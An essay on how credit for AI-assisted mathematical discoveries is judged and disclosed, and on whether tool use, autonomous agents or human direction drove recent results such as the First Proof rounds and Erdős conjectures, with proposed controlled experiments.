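Rules about names work partly through readers' judgments, which seem to put AI at a disadvantage. In *Which contributions deserve credit?* (2025), Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers how much credit a partner deserved for helping to write something. The answers depended on the type and size of the contribution and on who had taken the initiative. But participants consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human one for the same contribution. They also thought it important to disclose the AI's involvement.

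This survey was about writing, so the results may not carry over to a famous theorem, where the novelty of a machine's success might earn the machine extra credit. If they do carry over, naming both a person and an AI system would not be enough to show readers who did what, because readers would still tend to give the person too much credit.

In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues tested how people assign credit and blame to users of AI systems. About 1,800 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore read about someone who had produced helpful or harmful text using a standard language model, a personalized model trained on that person's earlier writing, or no AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalized model more credit for helpful text than they gave users of the standard model. The type of model made little difference to how much they blamed users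 for harmful text, except to some extent in China.

The finding supports part of the philosophers' claim that credit is harder to earn than blame. Participants seem to have treated the earlier writing as effort the user had already put in, but they didn't excuse users of the standard model when the text did harm. A mathematician who trains a model on twenty years of notes might therefore get more credit for its proofs than someone who types the same prompt into a public chatbot. That seems fair if the notes supplied the key ideas, but the participants were judging text and didn't have to work out where a particular idea came from.

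### What each rule rewards

These rules and judgments give people reasons to misreport what the AI did, though not all in the same direction.

| Rule or practice | Who gains by understating the AI's part | Who gains by overstating it |
|---|---|---|
| Only people can be authors | Authors who want credit for the AI's ideas | A company that publishes under its own name to promote its model |
| AI as a co-author without responsibility | Authors who want to look independent | The model's maker, and authors who want to share the blame for errors |
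| Disclosure that depends on the AI's role | Authors who want to avoid a special statement | Researchers whose employer or funder rewards the use of AI |
| Patents need a human inventor | The applicant | A competitor who wants to invalidate the patent |
| Prizes go to people | Anyone hoping to win | A company that values publicity more than the prize |

Authors often seem to understate AI's role. Caparelli Piochi cites a study of 950,000 papers, mostly in computer science, which estimated that 9–16% contained AI-written text, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. If those figures are right, at least two thirds of the papers with AI-written text didn't disclose it. The figures are from 2023 and 2024, and some authors probably only wanted help with their English.

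*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites evidence that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model, and that learning of such use lowers readers' opinion of a paper's quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Disclosure therefore does small but certain harm to a paper's reception, and authors who stay silent are unlikely to be found out.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* accepts only part of the argument that how much AI contributed hardly matters if the paper is good. On this argument, a chess player who uses a computer is cheating because chess tests what a player can do unaided, but the purpose of science is to produce knowledge. However, universities also use papers to decide whom to hire, so they need to know what the applicant can do. Otherwise they may choose skilled users of AI when they wanted skilled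 researchers. Some universities may be happy with that, but they should at least know which they are getting.

Companies have the opposite incentive, as the Leiden Declaration warns policymakers. OpenAI gives up little by refusing credit on behalf of its employees, since it doesn't need the prize money and "our model solved it alone" is better advertising than "our mathematicians solved it with our model". Its statement may still be true, but readers should want more evidence than they would from someone who had something to lose by saying it.

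*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* argues that disclosure must be mandatory, standardized and verifiable because it burdens the author but benefits everyone else. Compulsory logs would help, but a complete log can also help a competitor prove that no human conceived an invention. A company that hopes to patent its results therefore has a reason to keep poor records or avoid journals that require good ones.

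## Did autonomy or human direction produce these results?

How much an AI system did alone also matters for reasons other than credit. Since at least 2012, people have argued about whether AI can do valuable research as a tool, which answers a question and stops, or only as an agent, which pursues a goal over a long period. Part of the concern is safety, since a person can discard a tool's bad answer, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone notices.

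### Tools, agents and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished AI tools from AI agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that worried about powerful AI. One example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows drivers the best route and leaves them to decide whether to take it. An agent would also drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even a very powerful AI could work like Google Maps. A mathematician using such a system would ask for a proof or a list of approaches, read the reply and decide what to ask next.

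The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools for two reasons. The first is economic, since a system that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and less useful than one that acts on its own. The second is that solving a hard problem takes many small decisions, such as which data to look at, which calculation to run next and when to abandon an approach. A system that learns to make these decisions well will find better answers, even if people only want answers from it.

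In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead expected AI to develop as a large collection of services. Each service does a limited task with limited resources and then stops. It may plan and act while it works, but it needs no lasting goal of its own. Drexler argued that such services could together do whatever a single general agent could, including the research needed to build better AI.

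A discovery would support Karnofsky if an expert made it by asking a chatbot a series of questions, and Gwern if agents made it by running for weeks and choosing their own approach. But the agents' discovery wouldn't count against Drexler if they were given one problem and stopped once they had solved it, as OpenAI's agents did with Navier–Stokes.

Even a clear case of tool use can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT in October 2025 to prove that a method Yurii Nesterov proposed in 1983 for finding the lowest point of a function always converges. ChatGPT kept giving wrong proofs. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. This took about 12 hours over three days for a simplified version of the problem and a few more days for the full one. A harness can now, to some extent, check proofs, keep track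 of earlier results and decide whether to continue, as Ryu did, so the case doesn't show whether the proof needed a mathematician or whether an automated loop would have been enough.

### Why discoveries are weak evidence

It is hard to settle the argument by looking at discoveries, because the model, the harness, the computing power and the human guidance usually change together. A company with a new model is also likely to build better software around it, pay for a bigger run and have its own researchers organize the work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run combined all four. When such a run succeeds, any of the four could be the main reason, a problem statisticians call confounding. Jiang and colleagues therefore want evaluators to examine the whole workflow, including the resources used and every human intervention, not just the proof or the success rate.

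Unreported failures make this worse. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites a lecture in which Terence Tao listed the faults in the usual evidence. "Successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody can work out a success rate. Companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what those cost. Readers also can't tell how far mathematicians steered the search, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

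OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was better than most because it included the number of problems tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that 63% of the 372 are full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given 45%. Readers who saw only the list of solved problems could not have worked out the success rate.

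Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. But Leech and colleagues found that the company had published its prompts for only ten results. They also note that one of the most important results, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI's statement about single prompts may therefore not apply to it.

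Calling a result "autonomous" tells readers very little about what people did, because the word can mean that nobody gave hints, that nobody supervised the run, or that nobody chose the question. Someone could truthfully use it for all three of these results. Liam Price chose Erdős problem 1196, then gave the model no hints and left it to work. In the zeta case, Jarred Sumner made a few mathematical suggestions that led nowhere, but he kept deciding that the work should go on. Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied only a scope, so their agents chose the questions too.

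### Four success rates

Suppose researchers test one model on many problems of similar difficulty. The model either gives a single answer or works as a group of agents, and either has an expert to guide it or doesn't. These are the invented success rates:

| | No expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 40% |
| Agents | 45% | 60% |

All four numbers together are enough to rank the causes. Using agents adds 40 percentage points without an expert and 20 with one, an average of 30. Bringing in an expert adds 35 points to single answers and 15 to agents, an average of 25. Agents therefore matter slightly more. The Shapley value, with the 5% as the baseline, gives the same 30 and 25.

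The two contributions also overlap. Without overlap, the last cell would be 5 + 35 + 40 = 80%. It is 60%, perhaps because the agents discover some of what the expert would have told them.

The public usually sees only the last cell, because companies tend to use their best agents and their best people together. But the last cell would look the same if the success rates were these:

| | No expert | Expert |
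|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 50% |
| Agents | 15% | 60% |

In the second table, the expert adds 45 points with or without agents, while agents add only 10. The expert now contributes more than the agents, the reverse of the first table, and someone who knew only the 60% for both together could not tell which table was true. The quickest way to rank the two causes is to compare the results when only one is present. Agents alone reach 45% and the expert alone reaches 40% in the first table, compared with 15% and 50% in the second.

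Karnofsky's view depends mostly on the top right cell. That cell is 40%, so an expert can do valuable research with a tool, although agents without an expert do slightly better. If it were near 5%, even an expert could gain little from a tool.

### First Proof

First Proof, the series of research problems for AI systems, has come closest to filling in the column without an expert, though it began badly for this purpose. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026). They had never published the answers, and they kept them encrypted while people tried their AI systems on the questions.

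OpenAI entered a model it was still training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the model solved two of the problems at first and, in the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Meanwhile, researchers sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising. For some proofs, they got expert feedback and asked the model to expand or clarify parts. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. The later successes could have come from the extra training, the suggestions or more attempts.

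The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* called OpenAI's help to its model "rule-breaking", but the organizers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how entrants worked with their models. OpenAI admitted that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. Its researchers had kept no clear transcripts, and the company added an appendix of prompts that "aim to simulate" what they had typed. These are a weak substitute for the originals, since whoever reconstructs a hint may leave out the part that mattered. Google DeepMind's team had pasted in the questions unchanged, but comparing the two companies' entries can't isolate the effect of OpenAI's help because they also used different models and harnesses.

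For the second round, in June, the organizers ran every system themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave each system ten new problems and up to 24 hours, with no further interaction. Two or three experts graded each anonymous solution, and the table counts those that needed at most minor revisions. The October round also ruled out human input.

| Round | System | Models it used | Passed | Cost |
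|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | One prompt per problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| June | ProofCouncil harness | Mainly ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, plus three others | 6 of 10 | $3,186 |
| October | One query per problem | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| October | ProofCouncil harness | Five, including two versions of GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

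The UCLA harness gives the cleanest comparison because it used the same model as the single prompt. It cost 41 times as much as the single prompt and passed the same five problems.

ProofCouncil did better than the single prompt in June. It passed two problems that the single prompt failed, though a technical fault kept it from answering one that the single prompt passed. (First Proof's October figures imply seven passes for ProofCouncil in June, perhaps because they include this problem.) One of the two that only ProofCouncil passed was about a heat equation with random noise. The problem's authors had needed four to five weeks to solve it, and ProofCouncil found a different proof that impressed the referees. The single prompt's answer relied on an incorrect citation to get past the main difficulty. Checking by other models may explain the difference, but ProofCouncil also used models from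 Google and Anthropic, so both the models and the harness differed.

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and the single query each solved two more problems in October than in June. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists models from Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI under ProofCouncil, so its lead over the single query again can't be attributed to the harness alone. The two rounds used different problems, and with only ten in each, a difference of two could easily be luck.

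*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) returned to the June problems. A plain model passed four, two existing agent systems passed six and seven, and the paper's own system, Ansatz, passed all ten. However, a model graded Ansatz's answers, and the human solutions had been public since June, so the results are weaker evidence for agents than they appear.

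An AI system that runs without human help still relies on work people did beforehand. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed one of the June problems, wrote that its novelty lay in the definition of a new geometric object. He and his co-authors spent two or three hours trying to prove that the object had a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four systems in the June round also found counterexamples, but they started from the finished definition and a precise question about it. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with useful definitions or interesting conjectures.

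### Open problems with the failures included

The First Proof problems already had solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom instead used 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom had picked them as the most interesting and difficult on his website of Erdős problems. Each model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, in 15 and 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

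Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought the total number of conjectures settled to five. One of these was Erdős's own first serious problem, from 1931. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures settled nothing. The model settles about 3% of the conjectures on a fixed budget, but a company that announced only the five successes would have made it seem able to solve famous problems at will.

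These are good estimates for agents working without an expert, but there are no matching figures for single answers or for experts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite an earlier test on a different set of conjectures, in which adding subagents, persistent memory and a library of papers to a basic agent made no difference. That suggests the model mattered more than these additions, though even the basic agent worked in a loop.

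### The case for tools and human direction

A single query can now solve some research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten research problems for $36, and a far more expensive harness did no better in the one comparison that kept the model the same. Most of OpenAI's October results came from one prompt each, and Price got a proof of problem 1196 from a chatbot.

In all these cases, someone had already found a precise question worth answering. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". In the arrangement Karnofsky described, people decide what to ask and what to believe, and the system answers. If models are much worse at finding crucial lemmas than at proving them, this arrangement already provides most of the value of AI in research, and long autonomous runs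 mainly save people some time.

This case is weaker than it looks because a single query can now involve many steps. The model worked on problem 1196 for 80 minutes, and Leech and colleagues report that the October results took about three hours of computing each. In that time a model chooses approaches to try and drops some of them, and these are the internal decisions Gwern had in mind. Its user treats it as a tool, but it may be succeeding because it behaves like an agent while working on the answer.

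### The case for agents

The hardest results have mostly come from long runs. Large groups of agents produced the zeta and Navier–Stokes proofs, and GPT-6 Astra's successful attempts at the five Erdős conjectures took 5 to 84 hours each. ProofCouncil scored highest in both controlled First Proof rounds.

Gusev and Bernal Neira involved people the least. Their only standing instruction to the agents was to make "real, correct, useful progress" and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science, which the two researchers would need at least several months to review. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. The agents would have produced far less if they had waited for approval at each step, as Gwern's economic argument implies.

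Much of the human help also looks temporary. A harness can check proofs and carry the correct parts forward, as Ryu did by hand. In February, OpenAI's researchers were still suggesting strategies to an unreleased model. By June, a model anyone could buy solved five of ten new problems from one prompt.

However, nobody has shown that pursuing a goal over time made these runs succeed. The runs used far more computing power than a single answer would, and a tool that gave a thousand separate answers might have found some of the same proofs. Most of Gusev and Bernal Neira's output still awaits review, so its value is uncertain. Nearly all the famous runs worked on one fixed problem with an obvious end, so they fit Drexler's services at least as well as agents with lasting goals.

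### An experiment that could decide

Nobody has yet filled in all four cells for one model on the same problems. First Proof's procedure could be extended to do it:

1. Collect 200 research problems with unpublished solutions.
2. Use one fixed version of one model, and give it the same tools and the same computing budget for each problem in every cell.
3. For single answers, spend the budget on many separate attempts and let a fixed checking program pick one. The model can't carry anything over from one attempt to the next.
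4. For agents, let the model plan, keep notes, share results and decide how to spend the budget.
5. In the cells with an expert, give a specialist who doesn't know the solution four hours to read the output and send messages. In the others, have software send "keep going" on a schedule.
6. Assign the specialists at random, hide from the referees which cell each solution came from, and publish every failure.

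The equal budgets matter most, since otherwise the agents could do better just by using more compute. The scheduled messages separate the effect of expertise from that of encouragement. With 200 problems, chance could shift the measured gap between agents alone and an expert with single answers by about 10 points either way. The test could therefore detect the 35-point gap in the second invented table but not the 5-point gap in the first.

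If experts working with single answers did about as well as agents alone, Karnofsky's arrangement would be good enough for solving problems. If single answers still ranked near the bottom even with an expert, Gwern would be right that a system has to manage its own search. If adding an expert to the agents made no difference, human direction would no longer contribute to this part of research.

A second experiment would have to test whether it matters who chooses the questions. Some agents would get a broad scope and a standing instruction to make progress for three months. Others would get the same budget split into short tasks, and would report after each one to a person who sets the next. Referees would then judge which results were worth having, without knowing which group produced them. If the short tasks did as well, Drexler's services would be enough to get the research without building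 agents with open-ended goals.

At ProofCouncil's October cost of about $190 per problem, the first experiment's 800 runs would cost roughly $150,000, less than Adamczewski and Bloom spent on their Erdős problems. Finding the people would be harder than paying for the runs. The specialists would have to give 1,600 hours, and the referees would have to grade 800 solutions, about twenty times as many as thirty experts graded in June.
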